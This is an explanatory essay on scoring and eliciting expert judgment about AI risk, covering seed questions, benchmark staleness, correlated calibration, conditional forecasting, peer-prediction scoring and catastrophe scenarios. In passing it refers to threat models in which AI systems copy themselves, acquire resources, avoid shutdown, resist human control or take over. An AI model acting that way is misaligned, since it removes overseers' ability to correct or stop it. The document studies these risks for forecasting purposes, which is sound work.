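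Hanea and Nane also describe a target with no data of its own, a parasite infecting an oyster species in which nobody had studied it. The seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. An AI analyst could copy this design to test experts on how much AI helps criminals, asking how much the same AI system helps lawful security testers and how much earlier hacking tools helped criminals. Each question changes one part of the target and keeps the other. An expert who does well on both questions might still misjudge the combination, and Hanea and Nane say that researchers have yet to learn how well experts extrapolate from adjacent subjects.

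When a target draws on two disciplines, they recommend a balanced set of seed questions or a separate panel for each discipline. They also want the analyst to consult a couple of specialists when writing the questions. Those specialists can't then serve on the panel, which is a drawback when so few people are suitable.

### Where the questions could come from

The table compares five sources of seed questions for a target question such as how likely a criminal gang is to break into a company with AI's help. The ratings are rough judgments.

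| Source | Closeness to the target | Secrecy of the answer | Speed | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | Moderate | Good, except among insiders | Immediate | Short |
| Benchmark scores due within months | Low to moderate | Good | Months | Short |
| Controlled trials of AI assistance | High | Good until publication | Months to years | Moderate |
| Incident counts | Moderate for the number of attacks, low for success rates | Good for future counts | A month to a year | Moderate |
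| Episodes from earlier technologies | Low | Poor, unless the records are private | Immediate | Long |

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's course page recommends using official data that hasn't been published yet for seed questions. An AI company's unreleased test results are similar, because the analyst can have the answers at once and most experts can't find them. But company staff will know the results, and outside testers may too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, for example, describes tests that Epoch AI ran before the model's release. An analyst would have to keep these people off the panel or give them different seed questions.

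Test results also differ from what criminals can do with a model. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, so an expert could predict a model's test score correctly and still overestimate how much the model helps an ordinary gang.

Controlled trials come closest to the target because they measure how much AI helps people do something. They can also match the target's format, which Hanea and Nane consider essential. If the target is the percentage of attempts that succeed with AI, a trial produces the same kind of percentage. One trial can supply several seeds by covering several tasks, but the same participants and AI system affect all of them. Trials are also slow and expensive, so they are unlikely to provide a whole set of seeds.

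Counts are published regularly, but they can jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a public tracker of software vulnerabilities reported since 2022. In June 2026, 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, which Epoch AI says is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released its Mythos model. An expert who based her range on the previous four years of counts would have set it far too low. The jump came after companies began using Mythos to find and fix flaws, so it measures discovery by defenders, which might even reduce successful attacks.

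Past episodes, such as the spread of earlier hacking tools, don't become outdated in the same way. But specialists may remember the answers, and Hanea and Nane warn that seeds should not be a memory test. They also want a facilitator present when experts answer questions about the past remotely, but consider one unnecessary when all the seeds are predictions. Anyone alone at a computer could find most published AI results in seconds, which is a strong reason to prefer predictions.

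### How quickly a benchmark goes stale

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, originally 50, of which 48 are private. In July, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the record a few months later was six correct answers. Scores then rose quickly.

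| When | AI system | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original set |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original set |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original set |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original set, two problems fixed |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected set |

OpenAI reported the last score itself, in *GPT-6 Astra*; the others come from Epoch AI's tests. The benchmark was a good source of seed questions for about a year. In July 2025, a question about the best score a year later would have separated experts with different views of AI. By September 2026, a question about the next score was nearly useless, because almost anyone who followed the field would have answered between 95% and 100%.

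In early May 2026, even traders betting on the result gave only a 16% chance that the best score would reach 80% by the end of the year, and a 4% chance that it would reach 90%, according to the forecasting site Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% about a month later.

Part of that rise came from fixing faults in the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on June 12, 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If the faults in all 19 had kept right answers from counting, an AI system that solved every other problem would have scored 62% on the original 50. Some faults were probably less serious, and Epoch AI has not said how much of the rise they explain.

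Epoch AI had also changed the conditions before then. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the amount of text a model could process per problem. When Epoch AI tested the model Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Because of changes and errors like these, an expert can predict a model's mathematical ability well and still miss its official score.

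Manifold's rules allow an updated test "with comparable difficulty," but someone must then judge whether the test is still comparable after its faulty problems are removed. As with OSWorld's revised score, the analyst can avoid a dispute by specifying the version in advance, for example by committing to the original problems and grading even if someone later finds mistakes in them.

A benchmark can also lose its value if AI systems have seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI has not seen, so there is no sign that access helped. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the older ExploitBench, where OpenAI's previous best cyber model had scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned enough to build a new test from software flaws of the previous three months.

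Replacement benchmarks keep appearing. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. Nobody on a panel can know the solutions. But the benchmark tests a different ability, so an analyst who switches to it can't simply add an expert's new scores to that expert's old ones.

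### When every answer depends on the pace of progress

Benchmark scores, vulnerability counts and the results of AI assistance trials all depend on how capable AI becomes. If AI improves faster than an expert expected, many of the true values will be near the top of her ranges or above them. The usual calibration score counts each of these values as separate evidence that she is poorly calibrated, although they may all be high for the same reason.

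Yuri Calleo's October 2026 preprint, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, analyzes this problem. Calleo points out that an expert can be well calibrated and still make correlated errors, because calibration concerns only how often each range contains the truth. The chi-square test behind the score assumes that the errors are uncorrelated.

Suppose a calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, and the pace of AI progress creates a correlation of 0.5 between any two of their true values. About one time in 15, the pace will be at least 1.5 standard deviations faster than she expected. At exactly 1.5, an average of four true values will fall above her 95% quantiles and only about one below her medians. If her bins, from lowest to highest, hold 0, 1, 15 and 4 true values, her calibration score is below one in 10,000, even though her ranges were correct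 and the pace of progress was her only surprise.

Asking more questions of the same kind makes this worse. Calleo simulated calibrated experts whose seed questions were scattered over a square, with nearby questions more strongly correlated. At one moderately strong level of correlation, the usual test at the 5% level rejected 10% of these experts when there were ten seeds, 26% when there were 30 and 62% when there were 100.

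The correction uses the effective number of seeds, which is the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Calleo divides the actual number, N, by a "design effect," which measures how much the correlation inflates the test statistic on average. For experts who give the usual three quantiles, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, the design effect is at least

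1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρ

The design effect grows almost in proportion to the number of questions, N, so N divided by the design effect levels off. This effective number of questions can never exceed 3.684/ρ, which is about 14.7 when the correlation ρ is 0.25 and about 7.4 when it is 0.5. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds, so with a correlation of 0.25 throughout, no number of questions would be equivalent to 15 independent ones.

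Calleo's full formula gives lower numbers than the ceiling. Under it, 20 seeds with a correlation of 0.25 are worth about eight independent ones, and 20 with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about four. Even independent seeds provide little precision in such small numbers. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

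Here is an example of what the correction does to one expert. Her 20 true values fall 0, 5, 9 and 6 in the four bins, so six are above her 95% quantiles when she should expect one. The relative information is

0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.45) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) = −0.147 + 0 + 0.538 = 0.391

If the seeds are correlated, the analyst uses their effective number in the test statistic instead of 20.

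| What the 20 seeds are worth | Correlation between seeds | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent seeds | 0 | 15.6 | 0.0014 |
| 7 independent seeds | About 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 independent seeds | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.37 |

With 20 independent seeds, the expert clearly fails the test at the 5% level. If correlation makes the 20 seeds equivalent to only seven independent ones, she passes. The rows use the same answers and differ only in the assumed correlation. These corrected scores are approximate, and Calleo recommends computer simulation when there are few seeds or the correlation is strong.

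### Does the correction change real results?

Calleo applied the method to a panel on political violence with 21 seeds. Eight of these asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region, so a worldwide rise in violence would have affected all eight answers. The 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, though the estimate ranged from eight to 15 depending on how Calleo modeled the correlation. All 15 experts with complete answers scored below 0.001 on the usual test. The correction raised the best expert's score to 0.047, just short of passing, but the others still scored far lower. The panel still looked badly calibrated, though the evidence for this was weaker than the original scores suggested.

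Correlated seeds could also explain part of performance weighting's advantage in some of the 42 studies, out of 49, where it won. When researchers split such seeds at random into training and test sets, the same surprise affects both sets. An expert who happened to get it right will do well on both, whether or not she is well calibrated in general. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when splitting them, but does not rerun the 49 studies that way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

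Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily produce better weights. If the correlation affects all experts equally, the correction leaves their ranking unchanged and makes their weights more equal. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as the usual ones, or slightly worse. The experts whose usual scores were too low were mostly bad ones anyway. The correction is more useful for deciding whether an expert has really failed, or whether a study has enough seeds to justify unequal weights.

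The distinction could matter for the generalists on a mixed AI panel. A well-informed expert already knows something about the common cause, so her remaining errors are less correlated. In the simulations with the strongest correlation, the usual test rejected about a quarter of the calibrated experts who had no special information. An analyst might conclude that these experts are poor judges of uncertainty, even though they gave honest, wide ranges and met one large surprise.

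### A shared mistake may be the most relevant one

A serious objection to discounting correlated seeds is that treating several misses as one piece of bad luck can excuse the error the client should worry about. For example, an expert may have missed every seed because she firmly believed that AI progress was about to slow down. If the target also depends on the pace of progress, that belief will distort her estimate of the target too.

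Calleo's method can't distinguish a shared bias from bad luck, because both produce the same shift in a single set of answers. By design, it excludes any constant shift when estimating the correlation, so that biased experts don't receive a larger correction than others. Past data on the same quantities could help, but the records for AI are short and cover a period of rapid change.

Whether seed questions should test beliefs about the pace of AI progress depends on the target question. The total damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2028 depends heavily on how capable AI becomes by then, so an expert's record on the pace of progress is relevant. In SaferAI's questions, the AI system's capabilities are given, and experts estimate how much the system would help an attacker. An expert can be wrong about when such a system will arrive and still answer well, so seeds that mainly test beliefs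 about the pace of progress do not measure the relevant expertise.

The analyst can also reduce the confusion when writing the questions. She could ask for vulnerability counts under two or three stated levels of AI capability, and score only the answer whose condition comes true. She could require written reasons, which would show whether an expert had predicted a slowdown. She could also spread the seeds over several years. Four batches of five questions, a year apart, provide more evidence about an expert's judgment of the pace than 20 questions that all resolve in the same month, because the pace may be faster than the expert expected one year and slower the next. But this takes four years, and the experts' early scores may be out of date by the end.

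### A sample set for one risk-model parameter

The target question is again the gang's chance of breaking into a mid-sized company with help from an AI system of stated ability. The following invented set has 20 seed questions, all answered with percentages, like the target.

| Seeds | Number | Type | When the answer is available | Depends on AI progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trial participants who complete each of three safe break-in tasks with AI | 3 | Domain, prediction | When the trial ends | Yes |
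| Share who complete the same tasks without AI | 3 | Domain, prediction | When the trial ends | No |
| Success rates of authorized break-in tests at mid-sized companies last year, for five methods of entry | 5 | Domain, past | Now, in a security firm's private records | Mostly not |
| A new AI system's success rates on two tests built from recent software flaws | 2 | Adjacent, prediction | Within months | Yes |
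| Share of next month's serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within 30 days | 1 | Adjacent, prediction | Within about two months | Yes |
| Break-in success rates before and after three earlier hacking tools spread | 6 | Adjacent, past | Now, in private records | No |

Only six of the 20 questions depend strongly on AI progress. If those six have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 and the other 14 are independent, Calleo's formula gives an effective number of about 15. If all 20 depended on AI progress and had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the effective number would be about four. The figure of 15 is optimistic, because the same people take part in several trial tasks and one firm's records may share a bias. A correlation of just 0.1 among the other 14 would lower it to about 13.

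Most of the seeds that raise the effective number don't involve AI, so a security specialist who knows little about AI could earn a high weight. The analyst should compare the experts' rankings on the six AI seeds with their rankings on the rest. If the rankings agree, she has some reason to use the weights. If they differ, she should show the client the result under each set of weights and under equal weighting. Six correlated questions are too few to prove that an expert understands AI's effects, but they might show that the best judge of ordinary break-ins is badly wrong about AI-assisted ones.

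The panel couldn't include anyone who worked on the trial or had seen the private records. The analyst would also have to replace the three seeds about new tests and vulnerabilities for every round, and repeat the trial when a much more capable AI system appeared. Even then, the client would be relying on the transfer assumption, though only from one kind of break-in to a fairly similar one.

The distance is far greater for a question about an unprecedented outcome, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100. There are no past cases to supply domain seeds, and no trial can reproduce the outcome. The oyster approach also fails, because it relied on known cases of the same parasite and of the same host, and experts don't agree on any comparable cases for an AI catastrophe.

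More seed questions about break-ins would measure an expert's judgment of break-ins more precisely, but would not show whether she makes similar errors about governments' reactions or about AI systems that resist human control. To weight her estimate of the catastrophe by her seed score, the analyst needs a separate argument that her accuracy on the seed questions and on the catastrophe depends on the same knowledge or habits of judgment.

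## What can be done when no answer will arrive to score experts?

Researchers have proposed four ways to use expert judgment about an AI catastrophe when there is no outcome or close seed question to score the experts on. An analyst can look for related questions that will be answered sooner, score experts by how well they predict one another's answers, ask them to report how much they don't know, or have some people imagine disasters while others estimate how likely and severe those disasters would be.

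### Questions that would change an expert's mind

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the Forecasting Research Institute's method for finding questions that can be answered sooner, applying it to extinction from AI. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. They also asked which earlier events would change that probability most, and by how much. A conditional tree is a diagram that links such events to the final outcome and shows how much more or less likely each one makes what follows. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

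An indicator is useful to an expert if it has a real chance of happening and would change her estimate. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two into a "value of information", the share of her uncertainty about the final question that she expects to remove by learning whether the indicator happened. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. Her estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

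These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches her current estimate. If the average were 35%, she would be expecting to become more worried and should raise her estimate now. An analyst can check this without knowing the outcome.

Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, shows how much the indicator is worth to her. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

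Her entropy is 0.562 today, and she expects it to be 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or 0.533, after she learns the answer. On average, the indicator removes about 5% of her uncertainty, although it could cut her estimate by three-quarters.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The best popular question would have removed 0.28% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, while the best new one would have removed 6.34%. But the popular questions were easy to beat, since nobody had written them for this purpose.

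That best question is whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffectual. The second-best, at 3.55%, is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Events that would change a skeptic's mind tend to be disasters themselves, which limits their use as early warnings.

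The main objection is that the method measures how much people say they would change their minds. The eight superforecasters made some of these judgments in under a minute, and a person who has just watched an alarming event may find reasons why it doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as answers start to arrive in 2030, whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) hosts the final question with four of the indicators, which will provide a dated public record. If most forecasters don't revise as they said, the ratings were wrong. Even if most do, that only shows that the ratings described their thinking correctly, and the indicator could still be a poor sign of extinction.

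### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same kind of question to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement suggested the 11 specialists in the concerned group. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

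An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
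| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged, and the arguments may not have caused even that small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People chosen for extreme views also tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again, whatever happens in between.

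Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, though often debated, mattered less.

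Much of the disagreement was about timing. The groups gave similar odds that AI would eventually cause something terrible, such as halving the population, but the concerned group expected it mostly before 2100, while the skeptics spread the risk over the whole millennium. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

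The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A question about 2030 can hardly settle which starting point is better.

For both groups, one of the most informative indicators was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible if the colleague has looked at the evidence, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a whole group can stay wrong for a long time.

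The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how much experts in general would change their views. It also tested only the indicators that the participants and organizers thought of. Rosenberg and colleagues have published their measure and invite readers to find better questions. A single question about 2030 that resolved half the disagreement would refute the conclusion that near-term events explain little of it.

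### Mapping the structure of a disagreement

Comparing answers to the same conditional questions assumes that people divide the problem in the same way. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people often think in different basic terms, and suggests that they try using each other's breakdown of the problem with their own probabilities. If two people use the same breakdown and differ on one step, they can focus their discussion on that step. If one of them rejects the steps themselves, they have found a deeper disagreement that a single probability would not have shown.

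The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project builds diagrams of such arguments. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the project's working model of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into six probabilities. These include the chance that people can build AI systems capable of strategic planning, the chance that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the chance that humans fail to stop a takeover. The model multiplies the six probabilities, and users can replace any of them.

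Multiplying probabilities turns modest disagreements into large ones. Someone who answers 80% at every step gets a total of 26%, while someone who answers 65% gets 7.5%. Open Philanthropy had asked a number of AI safety researchers to review the report, and their probabilities imply a median risk of 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about one in ten such experts would put the risk above 17%, and one in 20 above 27%. The project calls this spread "meta-uncertainty" and carries it through the model instead of reporting one number. But the spread only describes how the reviewers' opinions vary, and the true risk could lie outside it.

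Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps, so the model has no total for them. The median covers only people who accept the structure of the argument, and they may be more worried than those who don't. Users can try to correct for this by adding general considerations to the model, such as what happened to other species when humans became dominant. They choose how much weight each consideration gets, but no data exist for setting those weights.

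The project's team has seen a shared model resolve a dispute before, when 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan for old oil platforms off the California coast after decades of deadlock. That dispute was about what to do, and a model can help people find a plan they can all accept. But the parties can't settle the probability of a catastrophe by compromise.

An analyst can test whether a map represents someone's reasoning by asking first for her overall estimate and then for her probability for each step. If a skeptic's overall estimate is 0.1% but her probabilities for the steps multiply to 7.5%, either she hasn't thought the question through or the map leaves out the reason she isn't worried. It would be more useful to ask her which is true than to average the two figures.

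### Scoring experts against one another

In 2021 Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Two groups of skilled forecasters, with no contact between them, answer the same question, and each person earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median. Her best clue to that median is the evidence the other group will probably see too, so she has a reason to study it and work out what a careful person would conclude.

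This works only if the truth is the most obvious answer for the two groups to agree on. If everyone has read that experts put the risk at 3%, each forecaster can expect the others to say about 3%, and both groups can earn full marks without thinking about AI.

The score also discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put the risk at 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If she is right about the median and the penalty is the squared error, her penalty is (0.10 − 0.01)², or 0.0081, for answering 10% and zero for answering 1%. This is a serious flaw on a question where a few people may have noticed something important.

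Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, deals with part of that problem by asking for two things. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Her score has two terms:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

In the first term, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave the same answer as she did, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of the shares people predicted for that answer. The second term scores her own predictions, yⱼ. It is zero if they match the actual shares and negative otherwise, and the organizer chooses its weight, α.

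Suppose a panel is asked whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe this century, and 60% answer yes. The method rewards answers that are more common than the panel expected. If the average predictions were 45% yes and 55% no, each expert who said yes earns ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, and each who said no gets ln(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32. With α set to 1, an expert who predicted that 55% would say yes loses 0.005 on the second term, while one who predicted 20% loses 0.38.

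The first term encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes AI is dangerous will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that belief than a nonbeliever will. She therefore expects the panel, on average, to underestimate how common the belief is, which makes her real opinion the answer most likely to earn a bonus. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this can reward a minority view if the minority is larger than people predicted.

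Prelec's proof requires a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. In a panel of 11, one person's answer changes the actual share by nine percentage points. If Rosenberg and colleagues are right that skeptics and worried specialists begin from different pictures of how the world changes, the assumption of a common starting point also fails on the question people want to use the method for.

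Even when both methods work as intended, experts can score well and be wrong, because the scores compare their answers with those of their peers, not with what happens in the world. If a mistaken argument has persuaded 60% of a panel to answer "yes" and people expected 45%, that answer still earns 0.29. The truth serum is designed to get people to say what they think, and honest people can share an error. Anyone who had perfectly predicted the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts about AI tests would have earned top marks for reciprocal scoring, even though those forecasts were badly wrong.

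Researchers can test these methods on questions that do have answers by checking whether people who score well against their peers are also accurate. Karger and colleagues found in 2021 that, on such questions, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. This suggests that reciprocal scoring does little harm when forecasters share good evidence.

The 2022 tournament is less encouraging. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but lower estimates later proved to be no sign of accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring and argues that it could save many lives even if the gains were modest and limited to plans one to five years ahead. It is more reasonable to hope for such gains than for an accurate probability for 2100.

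### Reporting ignorance separately

An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or almost no evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts report which is the case. He imagines a die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might say the probability of rolling a star is one in three, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. But you know of only one star among six faces, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Two faces are blank, so a star is possible on the other four, or 4/6.

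Lohn uses terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), so that

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

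For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn gives two triplets that both produce a probability of 0.25. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, and both her Belief and her Plausibility are 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997.

By the same arithmetic, the skeptics' first estimate in the adversarial collaboration, 0.001, could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 0.25 from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, and their probabilities would differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about how strong the reassuring evidence is. Lohn chose these triplets to show what is mathematically possible. He thinks the concerned group probably did see more evidence for catastrophe,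 since its members cited the extinction of other species, but nobody asked the participants.

The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme because it leaves out I, the ignorance term. Another common conversion splits I equally between the two outcomes.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Probability with ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
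| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| [0.001, 0, 0.999] | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row is an invented extreme case. Removing a trace of evidence against catastrophe raises Lohn's probability from 25% to 100%, although the expert still knows almost nothing. The two triplets that "both give 0.25" do so only under his conversion. His distinction between evidence and ignorance still holds despite this objection, but an analyst should ask for the triplet directly instead of working backward from a probability.

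### Can anyone check or use these numbers?

Combining several experts' judgments requires more choices from the analyst. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and, if the experts conflict, how to handle the conflict. If both experts count the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this 0.29 and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance.

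| What the rest means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opening statements can give a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on which of two rules is used to combine them. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same papers, the 32% counts those papers twice. In that case, Lohn recommends a different method that gives a result between the two experts' figures. He calls the variety of methods, and the paradoxes some of them produce, an important shortcoming.

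Belief and Plausibility are even harder to check than ordinary probabilities. Lohn warns that they can't be treated as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities when the analyst has combined conflicting experts. In those cases, analysts can't test them by checking whether the actual frequency falls between them. Even where that test is valid, a range from 0.001 to 0.997 would be compatible with almost any record. Lohn concedes that, with luck, there will never be enough catastrophes to show whether this approach or ordinary probability is more accurate. He defends the approach as a way to think and communicate more clearly.

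Researchers can test that claim by checking whether experts who report high ignorance change their estimates more when new evidence arrives than experts who report little. If they don't, the third number is of no use to a client. Researchers could also ask the same people again a month later, or run another adversarial collaboration with the extra questions. The method has failed by its own standards if the answers shift at random, or if the two groups understand their dispute no better than before.

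The objection that nobody can act on the numbers is partly right. The regulator who should adopt a $1 billion safety rule if the chance of disaster is above 2% has a clear reason to adopt it when an expert gives [0.25, 0.75, 0]. If the expert gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the 2% threshold lies between Belief and Plausibility, so she would adopt the rule if she acted on Plausibility but not if she acted on Belief. The triplet doesn't determine which she should use, and acting on Plausibility would justify a rule against nearly anything that nobody understands.

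She does learn something from it that she couldn't see in the single figure of 25%. If almost all of the answer is ignorance and the decision can wait, paying for research may be better than deciding now. Lohn asks policymakers to keep requesting probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and, separately, how strong it is against. These questions take little effort to add and are sensible even for an analyst who never uses the formulas. Lohn adds that Rosenberg and Karger (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version of the adversarial collaboration, also want researchers to give such alternatives more weight.

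### Separating the people who imagine disasters from those who price them

All of these methods need someone to have thought of the outcome first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bigger problem with advanced AI is that analysts can't list what might go wrong, and that people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst possible. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risk, would then estimate how likely each one is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The organizers would add the results to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it and start again with a new story.

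Separating the writers of the stories from the underwriters who assign probabilities is meant to restrain both. A writer who has spent weeks on a story may start to believe it is likely, and vivid details make a story more convincing even though each one makes it less probable. An underwriter with no stake in the story can call it frightening and still give it a very low probability.

The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

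Carpenter and colleagues back the proposal with a mathematical model. Suppose underwriters expect a certain disaster once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If an analyst who doesn't use the process has only a 30% chance of thinking of this disaster, her estimate will be $70 million a year too low on average. Over many such scenarios, these shortfalls add up to a large gap.

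The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe "there is no reality check" on the estimates. They allow for errors, but in that part of the model the errors cancel out. If underwriters overestimate every AI disaster tenfold, each new story adds to the error in the total. Carpenter and colleagues also find that an overly anxious panel could wrongly push a regulator into a ban, most easily in the early rounds.

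The terrorism exercise supports only half of the proposal, because its participants mainly estimate losses. An insurer can add up the value of property near a street corner, but has no comparable way to find the probability of an attack. It also isn't clear which attacks that probability should cover. A bomb at that exact corner on a particular date is almost impossible, so the useful figure is the probability of any roughly similar attack. But one underwriter may count any radioactive attack on an American city as similar, while another counts only car bombs in Atlanta.

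Underwriters learn from claims on events that happen fairly often. A client who trusts them on AI catastrophes has to make the transfer assumption again, this time about a different profession. The terrorism scenarios are also local and don't spread. Human extinction would leave no one to file or pay claims, so underwriters' experience has little bearing on it.

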